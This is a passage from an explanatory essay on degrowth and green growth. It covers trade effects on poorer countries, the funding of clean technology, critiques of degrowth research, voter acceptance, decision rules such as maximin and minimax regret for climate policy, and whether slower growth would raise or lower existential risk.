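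Even these higher figures fit within what the world uses today, so Hickel and Sullivan are right that a physical shortage does not keep people poor. But their estimate does not show how a government in Malawi could pay for hospitals, power lines and teachers. Poor countries would have to produce or import far more than they do now, which for them means growth. The argument supports directing that growth towards basic needs, but it does not establish how much rich countries would have to give up to allow it.

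### What happens to countries that sell to the rich?

Many poorer countries depend on exports to richer ones. In Scroll.in, the economists Claudius Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Birte Strunk describe this dependence as a dilemma for the degrowth movement. Clothing makes up more than 80% of Bangladesh's exports and employs about four million people, and fast fashion is high on most lists of industries to shrink. When shops in Europe and America closed in spring 2020, buyers cancelled or suspended about $3 billion of Bangladeshi orders within weeks.

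The damage can spread beyond the factories. A country that exports less earns fewer dollars to pay for fuel, food and foreign debts. Its currency falls, which makes imports more expensive and dollar debts harder to repay. In a 2026 simulation by Dario Leoni, Andrew Jackson and Tim Jackson, poorer countries suffered debt, inflation and unemployment when rich countries moved beyond growth without regard for these effects, according to *Themes / Economy* from CUSP, the research centre that Tim Jackson directs. The team concluded that poorer countries would need money from rich ones as well as a larger share of the world's resources.

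Degrowth advocates, who see present trade as a drain on poorer countries, would cancel debts, pay compensation and help those countries produce for their own people. These measures could make the change fair, but they require rich countries to give more while their own incomes fall. The models of France and Sweden suggest that public money would also become scarcer. Zwetsloot and colleagues do include payments abroad, funded from a budget surplus that shrinks towards 2050.

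### Would slower growth starve clean technology?

The Cambridge economist Jonathan Aldred (2026) argues in *Degrowth as climate policy* that a shrinking economy could slow decoupling. Companies would invest less in clean technology, governments would collect less tax to spend on it, and unemployment could disrupt the whole programme. He thinks degrowth advocates need to explain why this would not happen.

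Parrique makes two arguments against relying on growth to fund clean investment. The first is that extra income helps the climate only if people invest it cleanly, and governments often do not. France plans to spend €2 billion over five years on cycling and walking, about as much as it spends on motorways every year. The second is that the real constraint on a clean economy is the supply of engineers, steel and electricity rather than money, and shrinking some industries would free up that supply. Hickel gives the examples of car factories switching from SUVs to solar panels and engineers moving from work on private jets to work on trains.

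Parrique is right that the direction of spending matters more than the growth rate, because clean investment is a small share of GDP. The IEA put it at about $2.2 trillion in 2025, just under 2% of world GDP. If a rich economy stays flat for ten years instead of growing by 1.8% a year, its GDP ends up about 16% lower. To match the clean investment it would have made with growth, it would have to spend 2.4% of GDP instead of 2%, which a determined government could do.

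Aldred worries that a government with falling revenue might not be so determined. In January 2012, with Spain in recession and its deficit high, the government stopped subsidies for new renewable plants. By 2015 developers were adding almost no wind power there. Wind and solar need fewer subsidies now, but they need cheap loans, and lenders charge more when public finances look shaky. Workers who lose their jobs in shrinking industries also can't always move into clean energy. An advertising manager would need retraining to wire a heat pump, and garment workers in Bangladesh can't fill jobs building turbines in Denmark.

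Companies do more research when they expect larger sales, as well as when governments fund it. David Popp (2002) studied American energy patents and found that a 10% rise in energy prices raised the rate of energy-saving invention by about 3.5% in the long run. A smaller economy gives inventors a smaller market, but a strict limit on emissions could enlarge the market for clean products even while total output shrank, because every remaining fossil-fuelled furnace and lorry would need replacing. Slower growth therefore threatens clean innovation mainly when it leaves governments less able to enforce such limits or subsidise early buyers.

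### How good is the research on degrowth?

In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. They counted 17 that used a model, 31 that analysed numerical data and 23 that analysed interviews or similar material. They classed the remaining 87% as opinion. Van den Bergh has his own position in this debate, as the main proponent of agrowth.

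Savin and van den Bergh's more specific criticisms are harder to dismiss than their headline claim. Many studies rest on about ten interviews, or on places unlike the rest of the world, such as an American ecovillage of about 30 people and a Greek island with about 200. Some treat unplanned slumps in Japan, Greece or Cuba as examples of degrowth. Only two of the 561 studies mention climate policy in the title, abstract or keywords. Savin and van den Bergh also cite one study that concluded that shorter working hours threaten economic stability, and another that concluded that the first signs of degrowth would crash the stock market and push governments back to stimulating growth.

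Parrique (2024), in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, argues that their review missed important work by searching only titles. It left out the French model by D'Alessandro and colleagues, for example, which includes a degrowth scenario without using the word in its title. Only two of the 33 papers from a degrowth project led by the ecological economist Julia Steinberger would have qualified, though about half contained data or models. Parrique also objects that the review treats theory as opinion, which would also make most of Keynes's work opinion, and that it judges degrowth, a programme for democracy and welfare, by its climate policy alone.

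Parrique is right about the selection. Pérez-Sánchez and Slameršak cite a separate review that found 75 modelling studies on degrowth and post-growth within economics, more than four times the number in Savin and van den Bergh's sample. Savin and van den Bergh also include 84 editorials, letters, conference papers and other short pieces, which makes the share of opinion look larger. But a wider search would not make a study of an island of 200 people more representative. Parrique accepts that most of the literature is theoretical, and says it is still unclear whether there are enough models of whole economies.

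### Would voters accept it?

The word "degrowth" puts people off. Savin and van den Bergh describe a survey of 1,250 Canadians who rated "sustainable degrowth" the worst of several terms, while they saw "post-growth" as neutral and "green economy" as favourable. In surveys that compare the strategies themselves, degrowth is less popular than both agrowth and green growth. But an experiment with 200 people found that changing the label had little effect on attitudes or voting intentions.

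Dario Krpan and colleagues (2025), including Hickel and Kallis, gave British and American participants a full description of degrowth, covering shorter hours, public services and cuts to harmful industries. Large majorities supported it, and adding the label "degrowth" made little difference, but few supported the label on its own. However, people will usually support a description that lists the benefits and leaves out a pay cut, and respondents could agree without giving anything up.

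Swiss referendums are a harder test, because the results bind the government. In 2016, 77% of voters rejected a basic income. In February 2025, about 70% rejected a proposal to bring the whole economy within planetary boundaries in ten years, which is probably the closest any country has come to a vote on limiting the size of its economy. Ordinary climate policy has had mixed results. In 2021, a narrow majority rejected a law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later, 59% approved a net-zero law that subsidised new heating systems and imposed no new taxes.

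People in other countries also dislike visible costs. France froze its carbon tax after the "yellow vest" protests of 2018. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre then found that 70% of French people would reject a higher carbon tax even if the government returned all the revenue to adults in equal shares, mostly because they wrongly expected to lose money. Canada scrapped its consumer carbon price in April 2025, although most households got back more than they paid. The EU has delayed its carbon price on petrol and heating fuel until 2028, and the US Congress cut many clean-energy subsidies in 2025. Larsen warns in Prospect that far-right politicians are exploiting such resentment in Europe and South America, and that quarrels over growth help them.

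Voters sometimes support climate policy when given the chance. In November 2024, 62% of voters in Washington state chose to keep a law that caps emissions and makes companies buy permits. The permit revenue pays for programs such as free public transport for young people.

Savin and van den Bergh find it paradoxical that degrowth appeals to people frustrated that voters block effective climate policy, since it asks more of those same voters. Parrique largely agrees about the politics, calling degrowth "socially unacceptable but technically straightforward". He sees the opposite problem with green growth, which politicians accept even though nobody can be sure the technology will arrive in time. But the backlash against carbon prices suggests that it is not so easy to win support for green growth either, once it goes beyond subsidies.

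Parts of the slower-growth programme are politically easier to carry out than the whole. Governments have shortened working weeks, taxed wealth and restricted short flights without asking anyone to give up growth. Each of these policies can win votes from people who want more leisure, fairer taxes or quieter skies, whether or not they support slower growth.

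## How should the choice be made when no one knows whether technology will arrive in time?

Governments have to choose climate policies before they know how fast clean technology will spread. If they rely on it and it arrives late, the CO2 will already be in the air. If they restrain their economies and it arrives early, people will have given up income for little benefit. The econometrician Charles Manski (2023) points out in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* that when different policies work better in different possible worlds, and nobody knows which world we live in, it is logically impossible to maximise welfare, so we can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

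### Costanza's four futures

In 1989 the ecological economist Robert Costanza set out this choice as a table of two policies and two states of the world. Optimist policies rely on free competition and new technology. Sceptic policies assume that resources are limited and put community goals first. Costanza (2000), in *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis*, wrote a story set in 2100 for each combination:

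- In "Star Trek", optimist policies succeed. Cheap fusion replaces fossil fuels, and half of the 40 billion people alive live in space.
- In "Mad Max", optimist policies run into real limits. Oil runs short, the climate breaks down and corporations run what is left.
- In "Big Government", sceptic policies turn out to be stricter than necessary. Regulation delays fusion and slows growth, but the worst warming never happens.
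- In "Ecotopia", sceptic policies suit a world with real limits. People live in villages of about 200 and work 20 hours a week or less.

Costanza had the stories read to 418 people, who rated from −10 to +10 how they would feel about living in each world. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Optimists are right | Sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist policies | Star Trek: +2.5 | Mad Max: −8.1 |
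| Sceptic policies | Big Government: +1.0 | Ecotopia: +5.8 |

Costanza applies maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −8.1 under optimist policies and +1.0 under sceptic policies, so he recommends sceptic policies.

Minimax regret also favours sceptic policies. This rule picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Sceptic policies fall short by 1.5 points (2.5 − 1.0) if the optimists are right, while optimist policies fall short by 13.9 points (5.8 + 8.1) if the sceptics are right.

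Neither rule uses probabilities. A government willing to estimate the chance p that the optimists are right can compare average outcomes instead. Optimist policies do better on average if

2.5p − 8.1(1 − p) > 1.0p + 5.8(1 − p)

This simplifies to 1.5p > 13.9(1 − p), so p must exceed 13.9/15.4, or about 90%. On these ratings, a government should rely on technology only if it is at least 90% sure that technology will succeed.

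### How solid are the ratings?

Costanza calls the survey preliminary and unscientific. Of the 418 people, 260 were attending a speech at a college in Iowa, 102 were at lectures at two Swedish universities, 17 were in a class on ecological economics, and 39 answered online.

A later survey used a better sample. *A public opinion survey of four future scenarios for Australia in 2050* (Chambers, Costanza and colleagues, 2019) questioned 2,083 people chosen to represent the Australian population, and avoided loaded names such as "Catastrophe", which other studies had used. Of these people, 73% ranked a future called "Community Well-being" first or second out of four, compared with the 50% that random ranking would produce. But the survey cannot replace the numbers in Costanza's table, because it asked only what kind of society people would like. It dropped the distinction, made in the earlier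 *Scenarios for Australia in 2050* (Costanza, Kubiszewski and colleagues), between futures where limits constrain growth and futures where technology overcomes them.

The stories also combine many things, so people may have rated Star Trek lower because of its 40 billion inhabitants, not its cheap clean energy. Descriptions of the sceptic's outcome in a world with limits have also become more favourable. Costanza called it "tolerable" in 1989, and Costanza (1993) called it "sustainable". By 2000 it was a world of short working weeks and community music, and it got the highest rating of the four.

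The break-even chance depends most on the rating for Big Government. In that story, sceptic policies slow growth a little but bring a more equal world that still gets rid of fossil fuels. In the models of France and Sweden, shrinking the economy strained public finances, and a badly managed programme could bring mass unemployment. If Big Government were rated −5 instead of +1, the break-even chance would fall to about 65%.

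Costanza also assumes that sceptic policies always succeed when limits are real. But rich countries could shrink their economies and still suffer severe warming if emissions elsewhere kept rising. The table shows how the break-even chance changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Optimist policies do better on average if the chance that optimists are right exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original ratings | 90% |
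| Ecotopia rates only +1 | 86% |
| Sceptic policies end in Mad Max half the time when limits are real | 82% |
| Star Trek rates as highly as Ecotopia | 74% |
| Big Government rates −5 | 65% |
| Big Government rates −5, and sceptic policies fail half the time | 48% |

Costanza says his conclusion does not depend much on the exact ratings. That is true under maximin as long as sceptic policies cannot end in disaster. If they can, disaster is the worst outcome of both policies, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

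One part of Costanza's Mad Max scenario has already proved false. It assumed that solar panels would never become cheap enough to compete even with coal, and that their price would rise with the price of oil. Solar power now undercuts new coal plants almost everywhere. Costanza allowed for such developments, writing that the table would have to be weighted by probabilities if the prospects for cheap, clean and unlimited energy were very good. He compared relying on such an invention to jumping off a building and hoping to invent a parachute on the way down. Clean technology now exists for electricity, but it may not be deployed in time. For steel, cement, aviation and cattle, it is still being designed.

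### When the cautious policy might fail

The economist Harry Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, shows that maximin can rule out climate policy if the policy might fail. Suppose that cutting emissions costs C and that climate change would cause a loss L. If a government acts and the policy fails, society loses C + L. If the government does nothing, society loses at most L. A government following maximin, which compares only worst cases, would therefore never cut emissions if there were any chance that the cuts would not work.

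Minimax regret avoids this problem by choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the government acts and the policy turns out to be useless or unnecessary, its regret is the wasted cost, C. If it does nothing when action would have worked, its regret is the avoidable damage minus that cost, L − C. The second regret is larger when L is more than twice C, so the rule is to act in that case.

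Ending growth in rich countries would cost about $435 trillion of output by 2050 and avoid about 0.02°C of warming. Under Clarke's rule, the benefit would have to exceed $870 trillion. At the highest damage estimate described earlier, Bilal and Känzig's 12% loss of world output per degree, avoiding 0.02°C is worth about $260 billion a year in today's economy, or $26 trillion over a century. Even if the future economy were several times larger, the benefit would fall far short, unless most of the lost output was worth almost nothing to the people who lost it.

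Clean electricity easily passes the test. Way and colleagues found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save money even without counting the climate benefit, so in the most likely case C is negative.

### Unlikely but extreme warming

Comparing average damage may be a mistake if there is a small chance of an enormous loss. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrated this with two probability curves for how much the world would eventually warm if CO2 doubled. Both give an even chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. As warming becomes more extreme, its probability falls much faster in the "thin-tailed" curve than in the "fat-tailed" one.

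| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 8°C | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | Less than one in a million |

We cannot tell from existing data which curve is right, because nobody has observed warming this extreme. The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range from 2–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, so both curves now look too pessimistic. But the thickness of the tail is still uncertain.

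In an earlier paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman concluded that the expected benefit of preventing extreme warming could be infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, and that its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, the expected benefit is infinite if warming could reduce consumption almost to nothing and the probability of such losses falls slowly enough as the losses grow. Taken literally, the theorem means that society should spend nearly all its income on cutting emissions.

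Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, replied that the value of an extra dollar can be very large but not infinite. In Pindyck's simple example, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T and multiplies the value of an extra dollar by (1 + T)². At 10°C, consumption is down by 91% and an extra dollar is worth 121 times as much as today. On average, a future dollar is worth 13 times as much as today if the distribution of possible warming has a thin tail, and infinitely more if it has a fat one. But if the value stops rising at 10°C, because things can hardly get worse, the average is about 13 times with either tail.

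This objection does not refute Weitzman's more modest point. Under one standard formula, 10°C of warming reduces output by only 19%. Spread over two centuries, that is equivalent to lowering annual growth from 2% to 1.9%, so almost any analysis that uses the formula will make extreme warming look unimportant. Weitzman concludes that the main reason to limit greenhouse gases is to insure against catastrophe.

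By this argument, every tonne of CO2 avoided is worth more, whether the saving comes from a solar farm or a cancelled flight. That is a reason to cut emissions further, still starting with the cheapest cuts. But the cuts also need to hold up if technology falls short. A climate plan that relies on hydrogen will fail if hydrogen stays expensive, whereas eating less beef cuts emissions however the technology turns out. Some demand reduction can therefore be worth more than the tonnes it avoids would suggest.

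### Regret across many possible worlds

*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) is the most developed use of minimax regret in climate policy. It covers six climate models and seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. Part of the disagreement about the right rate is moral, because it depends on how much people care about future generations.

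The six models and seven rates give 42 possible worlds. For each, DeCanio and colleagues calculated the path of emissions cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and the climate damage. They then calculated each path's regret in the other 41 worlds, meaning how much more it would cost than the best path there, and did the same for a policy of doing nothing. Finally, they picked the policy whose largest regret was smallest.

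Varying the assumed cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming gave nine versions of the calculation. In all nine, the winning policy was one designed for a discount rate of 2%, close to the bottom of the range. It won because a government that cuts emissions too much wastes some money, while one that cuts too little may lose a large part of future income. In one example with a discount rate of 5%, doing nothing costs 0.8% of the value of all future output, and the best policy costs 0.5%. At a rate of 1%, doing nothing costs 42% and the best policy costs 3.5%.

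Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine versions. It went higher, to as much as 2.7°C, only when DeCanio and colleagues assumed the highest cost of cutting emissions. So the cheaper clean technology is, the less warming a cautious government should accept.

However, the study compares faster and slower emissions cuts, not faster and slower economic growth. It also treats the cost of cutting emissions as known within each version, although that is the main uncertainty in the debate about green growth. It starts from a scenario of very high fossil fuel use, which exaggerates what would happen if governments did nothing.

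### Three speeds and four policies

Governments have more than two policies to choose from, and technology can succeed partly or late. The next table compares four policies in worlds where clean technology spreads quickly, moderately or slowly. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to be roughly consistent with the evidence in earlier sections.

"Market-led" means little policy beyond what already exists. "Clean technology" means strong carbon prices, regulation and public investment. "Clean technology plus sufficiency" adds cuts in high-emission consumption such as beef and frequent flying. "Planned degrowth" includes all these measures and also ends growth in rich countries.

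Each cell gives peak warming, then the total loss from climate damage and the cost of the policy, as a percentage of world income. Damage is twice the square of the warming, which gives 8% at 2°C and 18% at 3°C, in the middle of economists' estimates. The clean-technology policy costs nothing if technology is fast, 1% of world income if it is middling and 2% if it is slow. Sufficiency adds another 1% for the pleasures and convenience people give up. Ending growth in rich countries would reduce world output by about 12% on average up to 2050. The table includes only a quarter of that, 3%, to allow for the degrowth argument that much of this output adds little to people's lives.

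| Policy | Fast technology | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-led | 2.0°C, 8.0% | 2.5°C, 12.5% | 3.0°C, 18.0% |
| Clean technology | 1.7°C, 5.8% | 1.9°C, 8.2% | 2.4°C, 13.5% |
| Clean technology plus sufficiency | 1.6°C, 6.1% | 1.8°C, 8.5% | 2.2°C, 12.7% |
| Planned degrowth | 1.6°C, 9.1% | 1.7°C, 10.8% | 2.1°C, 14.8% |

Clean technology alone does best if technology is fast or moderate, and adding sufficiency does best if technology is slow. Adding sufficiency is the best choice under maximin, because its worst loss (12.7%) is the smallest. It is also the best choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for clean technology alone, 3.3 for degrowth and 5.3 for the market-led policy. A government that uses probabilities instead should add sufficiency if it thinks the chance of slow technology is more than about a quarter.

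If clean technology advances slowly, the gap between the market-led policy and any of the others is several times larger than the gap between the two best policies. Adopting strong clean-technology policy is therefore the most important decision, and adding sufficiency is a smaller improvement.

### What would change the winner?

In the scenario where clean technology arrives slowly, planned degrowth would be the best option if people valued the lost output at less than about 7% of its market price. It would lower peak warming by 0.1°C more than clean technology plus sufficiency, a benefit worth about 0.9% of world income, but ending growth would remove about 12% of output. If degrowth advocates can identify output that is worth so little, however, a government could restrict it directly, and the savings would count as sufficiency.

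Degrowth could also be the best policy if climate damage were higher. It costs 3% of world income in the table, so the extra tenth of a degree of warming it avoids would have to be worth that much. Bilal and Känzig's estimate implies that it is worth 1.2%. A tipping point known to lie between 2.1°C and 2.2°C would change the result, but nobody knows the thresholds that precisely.

The third assumption is about how much ending growth would lower emissions. If it lowered peak warming by 0.4°C instead of 0.1°C, ending growth would be the better choice in the slow world, though only narrowly. That might happen if slow growth spread from rich countries to the whole world, but then poor people would bear much of the loss.

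Other assumptions favour the opposite side. If weak public finances slowed the spread of clean technology, degrowth might turn a middling world into a slow one, and degrowth's loss would rise from 10.8% to 14.8%. Sufficiency might cost less than 1%, because eating less meat and driving less improve people's health. If it cost nothing, it would be worth adding in all three worlds.

The table also assumes that governments carry out each policy in full, and voters may not let them. If the three speeds are equally likely, sufficiency reduces the average loss by less than 0.1 points, while falling back to the market-led policy would add nearly 4 points. Sufficiency measures would therefore do more harm than good on average if they raised the chance of a backlash that ended the whole climate programme by two percentage points. If technology were known to be advancing slowly, they would justify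 an increase in that risk of up to 16 points. The choice of measures matters a great deal, because a levy on frequent flyers affects few voters while a higher fuel tax affects millions.

### Plans that change with the evidence

Costanza justifies maximin partly by saying humanity can play this game only once. But he also says the decision is not final, because people learn as they go. If governments can change course, they can choose a first step and decide in advance what evidence would make them change it.

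Lempert and Schlesinger (2000), in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change*, tested this idea with a computer model that compared the costs and benefits of three strategies across a wide range of futures. One strategy made no early emissions cuts, and another held world emissions near their 1990 level until the middle of the century. The third, an adaptive strategy, began with a level of cuts between these two and cut faster if climate damage rose or clean technology became cheap. It did much better on average than either fixed strategy, unless forecasts were about 95% accurate.

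They call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well in nearly every future, even if it is not the best in any of them. They also say a good plan has three parts. Shaping actions make a better future more likely, as subsidies for early solar panels did. Hedging actions limit the harm if things go badly, and signposts are observations that show when to change strategy.

Their starting point is out of date, because emissions are now far above the 1990 level and the carbon budget is much smaller. Waiting for damage to appear is also dangerous, because an ice sheet may pass its threshold long before anyone notices. Signposts for clean technology would give earlier warning.

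*Shaping the Future* (Scientific American, 2005), by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, applies the method to growth. Its model has two key uncertainties, the rate of economic growth and the rate of decoupling without new policy. Continuing present policy works well when decoupling is faster than growth and fails badly when it is slower. A crash programme of investment and regulation avoids catastrophe but can cost more than necessary. The researchers preferred a strategy that sets strict emissions limits and relaxes them if they become too expensive, though they admit that it performs poorly when innovation is extremely expensive.

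This weakness is serious here because cleaning up the economy costs most when technology disappoints, so the limits would loosen just when the climate most needed protection. A cautious government would instead bring in stronger limits on demand if technology fell behind. For example, it could pass a law now that raises charges on frequent flying, large cars and beef if clean technology misses certain milestones by 2030.

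The milestones have to measure progress in technology. Lempert and Schlesinger warn that emissions are a poor short-term signpost because economic ups and downs affect them more than climate policy does. The dip in emissions projected for 2026, for example, depends on a disruption to oil supplies. Better signposts would be whether clean electricity grows faster than demand over several years, whether companies decide to build the clean steel and cement plants they announce, and whether long-duration energy storage becomes cheap.

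The triggers also have to come early, because a delay of five years would nearly double the yearly emissions cuts needed to stay within the 1.7°C budget. A government that waited until it was certain about the technology would probably exceed that budget.

### Which mistakes can be undone?

Costanza argues that policies sceptical of technology keep more options open. A cautious society that discovers cheap fusion can start using it, but one that relied on technology and collapsed could not easily build Ecotopia. Economists call the worth of this flexibility "option value". Clarke explains that it often favours waiting, because a government that delays an irreversible investment can first learn whether the investment is needed. But when the possible harm is also irreversible and nobody can escape it, a cautious government should act early, as people buy insurance before a fire. Pindyck notes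 the same conflict, since CO2 stays in the air for centuries and money spent on insulating homes or redesigning cars cannot be recovered either.

Uncertainty favours building clean energy early, because building too much is a smaller mistake than building too little. An unnecessary solar farm still produces electricity and costs little more than the plant it replaced, whereas excess CO2 is slow and expensive to remove from the air.

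The argument for keeping options open does less to support ending growth. A rich economy that stopped growing for ten years could later grow faster and catch up, but the schools, hospitals and research that the lost income would have paid for would come late or never. Governments can also lose options through neglect. A government that never builds bus routes, insulates homes or reforms pensions that depend on growth cannot cut demand quickly when a trigger requires it. Preparing for slower growth is much cheaper than imposing it, and is useful if growth slows for other reasons.

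### What to do in every case

Several measures are worth taking whether technology turns out to be fast or slow:

- **Power lines, faster permits and cheap finance.** Clean electricity now needs these more than it needs subsidies.
- **Ending deforestation and leaking less methane.** Both mostly need enforcement and money, not inventions.
- **First plants for clean steel, cement and long-lasting storage.** If costs fall, every country benefits. If they don't, governments learn early that they need to cut demand.
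- **Home insulation and public transport.** They lower bills and reduce the amount of clean energy that countries have to build.
- **Less beef and smaller cars.** These save emissions at little cost to total output, and would still reduce land clearance and mining in a world with clean energy.

Lempert and Schlesinger similarly argue from their modelling that building the capacity to monitor the climate, regulate emissions and spread new technology would do at least as much good in the long run as meeting a particular near-term target.

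Clean technology and lower demand usually complement each other. When energy demand grows more slowly, countries can meet the same climate target with fewer new wind and solar farms each year. Smaller electric cars need smaller batteries, which leaves more battery capacity for other uses. Cheap clean energy makes it easier to provide everyone with decent heating and transport, which is the goal of sufficiency.

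Consuming less and switching to clean technology can hinder each other. If people keep their cars longer to consume less, old petrol cars stay on the road. When electricity demand is flat, new solar farms have to replace coal plants that are already paid for, which is harder than winning new customers. Shrinking tax revenue can lead lenders to charge higher interest rates, which make solar power much more expensive. Cheap clean power can also encourage people to buy larger cars and homes, which use more steel and cement.

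Governments can avoid most of these conflicts by cutting demand where emissions are high and protecting investment that replaces fossil fuels. For example, they could tax new SUVs but subsidise scrapping old petrol cars, or restrict airport expansion while building railways. A general squeeze on spending would cut both high-emission activity and the investment needed to replace fossil fuels.

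## Would slower growth make the long-run future safer?

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of a collapse so deep that civilisation never recovers. Countries can recover from recessions and from most kinds of climate damage, so over centuries a policy's effect on existential risk, even if slight, could matter more than its effect on incomes. Some researchers think slower growth would lower the risk, because a smaller economy does less harm. Others think slower growth would raise it, because richer societies protect themselves better.

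### Could climate change end civilisation?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He gave nuclear war the same chance and all causes together 1 in 6, so climate change makes up less than 1% of his total. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to treat the numbers as objective or precise.

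Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* gives two reasons why the risk from climate change now looks lower. Because people changed what they did, emissions are heading for the lower middle of the range that scientists once considered, well below the worst scenario, RCP8.5. Better evidence has also led the IPCC to think it 95% likely that doubling CO2 would warm the world by less than 5°C.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even 7 to 10°C of warming would be unlikely to cause collapse directly. Such warming would bring terrible heat and drought to poor tropical countries, which he calls a "colossal injustice" (quoted in Schliesser 2022, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*).

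A researcher who studied climate change for the book built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The researcher estimated that burning all the fossil fuel companies could recover would most likely warm the world by 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds itself until nothing can live, would need at least seven times today's concentration of CO2, more than the recoverable fuel could produce.

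The indirect risk, mainly that climate change helps start a war between great powers, is harder to estimate. The same researcher's best guess was also about 1 in 100,000. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours allows for up to about 1 in 1,000, according to *climate change problem profile*, an online discussion of its work. Critics object that these low figures leave out how one crisis can set off another.

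Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make that objection at length in *Climate Endgame*. They give four reasons for concern. Climate change contributed to the fall of past societies and to all five mass extinctions. It could trigger wars or epidemics. It could put many systems under stress at once, so that they fail together. And it could leave people unable to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war. They calculate that by 2070, with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today.

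Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that the worst cases deserve study but say that the IPCC and the wider public debate already overemphasise them. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, maintain that these risks are plausible and neglected.

The two sides partly measure different things. Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate is for an existential catastrophe, which involves a permanent loss, while Kemp and colleagues define a global catastrophe as the death of a quarter of the world's people along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. Two billion people could die in a catastrophe that was not existential. Kemp (2023) argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not even a sensible question. Kemp and colleagues do not estimate the probability of either outcome, so their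 argument shows that the low estimates are uncertain, but not that they are wrong.

### How growth could buy safety

The best-developed argument that growth makes humanity safer comes from a mathematical model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year. The chance of never having one depends on the sum of all future hazard rates:

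chance of survival = e^(−total hazard)

Suppose the hazard rate, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity, is 0.1%. If it stays there, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost none of lasting 10,000. If it halves every century, the hazard summed over all future years is about 0.14, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 87%. If humanity passed through the same stages of technology twice as fast, it would spend half as long in each, so the sum would halve and the chance would rise to 93%. Permanent stagnation would keep the hazard rate at its present level, making catastrophe certain eventually.

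This assumes that later technology is safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask why it would be. Their second model has four assumptions:

- Technology, A, grows steadily and sets the most that people could consume.
- People consume a share, x, of that maximum. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or by banning dangerous products.
- The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than both α and 1. Technology therefore raises risk if people do nothing, but they can lower risk by putting every gain into safety.
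- An extra dollar matters less as people get richer, at a speed set by a number called γ. A planner balances consumption against safety and gives less weight to the future than to the present.

At first people are poor and the planner spends nothing on safety, so risk rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner spends heavily on safety and risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, meaning that when income doubles, an extra dollar is worth less than half as much. Most estimates of γ are above 1.

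In their example, technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5 and the hazard rate today is about 0.1%. Risk peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the same numbers, their formulas also imply that safety would eventually slow consumption growth to 0.8% a year, while technology keeps growing by 2%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and gives the sharp rise in research on alternative energy as a possible example. It concludes that, other things being equal, safety deserves more attention than faster growth.

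The model's result changes when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose every new kind of experiment carries a 1% risk, regardless of when it takes place. Doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never doing them removes it. If doing many at once makes each one more dangerous, faster progress raises the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in the revised paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive". That rate may still have an upper limit, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

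### Stuck at a dangerous level of technology

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Humanity can already build nuclear weapons and engineer germs, but has poor defences against either. If progress stopped, people would live with those dangers for centuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* compares this to buying many lottery tickets for the destruction of the world. MacAskill thinks stagnation is a real possibility, because each researcher now achieves less and population growth is slowing.

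In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), he also worries that a stagnant society might favour hierarchy and conformity because there would be less economic reward for science and critical thinking.

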